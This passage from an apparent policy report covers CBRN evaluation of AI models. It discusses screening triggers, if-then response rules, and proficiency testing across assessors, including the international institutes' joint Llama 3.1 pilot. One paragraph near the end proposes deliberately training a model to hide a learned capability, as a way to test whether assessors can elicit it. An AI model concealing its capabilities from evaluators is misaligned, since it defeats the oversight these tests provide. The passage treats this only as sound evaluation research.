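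Vanschoren's two triggers are a model's general capabilities and its tendency to cause specific kinds of harm. To limit costs, evaluators would first run fairly cheap capability tests on all models. They would then run more demanding tests, covering CBRN and other risks, on models that exceeded a minimum level of capability or were intended for high-risk uses. This would save experts' time, but the initial screen could defeat one purpose of the second trigger, which is to catch models that are dangerous despite modest general ability. A small model with unusually good knowledge of chemistry might never reach the chemical test. Adding a short set of questions from each CBRN domain to the screen would make this less likely.

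Most of these schemes need a good test before they can work. The Belfer Center's auditors and Virginia's verification organisations would both need standards to apply. Creating the institutions first could still help, because a body with money and a deadline might commission the test. But a licence or seal that is not based on an agreed CBRN test would add little to the assessments that regulators already receive.

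### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

Even with a common test, governments would still need to decide how to act on the results. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's AI evaluation institute, which recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

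"If-then" rules link a specific finding to a response that officials have already chosen. Participants in workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported the approach. Berke, Haydon and colleagues set out a fuller version in RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published on 8 December 2026. They link several hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, including steps that governments can take before a tool reaches a threshold. They argue that existing rules can't respond to new capabilities in near real time.

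Their thresholds concern specialised biological tools, so a regulator couldn't apply them directly to a chatbot. A specialised tool may do one narrow job, such as predicting a protein's properties, and researchers can check its predictions against laboratory results. A chatbot can help with many parts of a project, and how much it helps depends on the user. The general approach could still work for chatbots. For instance, if two assessors found that a model exceeded a set score, a rule might require the developer to restrict the model's biological help to verified users within a week. Companies would then know the consequence in advance, unlike Anthropic in the case of Fable.

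### Checking that assessors agree

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water also need to know whether their results are comparable, and they can check this through proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory an identical sample, usually without revealing the correct value, and compares the results they return. Laboratories with unusual results can then look for the cause. The OPCW uses proficiency testing to help decide which laboratories may analyse samples for chemical weapons inspections.

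Organisers often express a laboratory's error as a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) ÷ *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable. If the accepted value is 20 and the acceptable standard deviation is 2, a laboratory that reports 27 has a z-score of 3.5. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 means the laboratory needs to find out what went wrong.

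For AI, the sample would be a model whose weights, settings and safeguards stay the same throughout the exercise. Several assessors would test it separately and publish all their scores. In one round, they could use the same questions and instructions, which would reveal mistakes in running the test. In another, they could choose their own methods, which would show how much the result depends on the assessor's judgement.

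Governments have already tried something similar on other subjects. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their results on school mathematics problems differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three had used the same general prompting method. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, they traced the differences to how they extracted the final answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%.

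On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in that of the United States, which had done extra work on its prompts. If a developer had set a limit of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test. These were easy public tests, chosen to study the process rather than the model. The results are still good evidence for agreeing on some rules early, because the largest disagreement in mathematics came from details that a written procedure could easily settle.

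An invented example shows what a regulator could learn from a CBRN version. Suppose five assessors run a biology test on one frozen model and report scores of 52%, 55%, 57%, 61% and 70%. The average is 59% and the standard deviation is about 7 points. If each assessor's own score varies by a standard deviation of only 3 points when it repeats the test, the standard deviation due to differences between assessors is

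√(7² − 3²) ≈ 6 percentage points

Suppose one of these assessors tests a new model, which scores 50% against a limit of 60%. The assessor's own variation gives a margin of about 6 points either way, so the model seems safely below the limit. But the spread between assessors gives a margin of about 14 points, so another competent assessor might have scored it above the limit. A regulator who had seen the comparison would know to ask for a second assessment.

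Five assessors would give only a rough estimate of the spread. In this example, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie between about 4 and 20 points. The field has few qualified teams, so organisers might have to repeat the exercise on several models. They would also have to share sensitive questions with every participant or use harmless substitutes. An open-weight model would be the simplest to start with, because every assessor could keep an identical copy.

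Agreement between assessors would not prove that they were right. An organiser can prepare a water sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows how much a model could really help an attacker. The organiser could partly solve this problem by training a model on an invented, harmless subject and making it hide what it had learned. The organiser would then know what the model could do and could see which assessors discovered it. This would test how well assessors can elicit a model's capabilities, but not whether their biology questions were relevant to weapons.

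No comparison of this kind appears to be public for CBRN, although governments may have run one in secret. The international network, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, has published two further joint exercises since the pilot. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers agents, with tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The closest examples in biology are the joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the separate evaluations of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio and the US government's centre. In both cases more than one organisation tested the same model, but neither case produced published independent scores on the same CBRN test.
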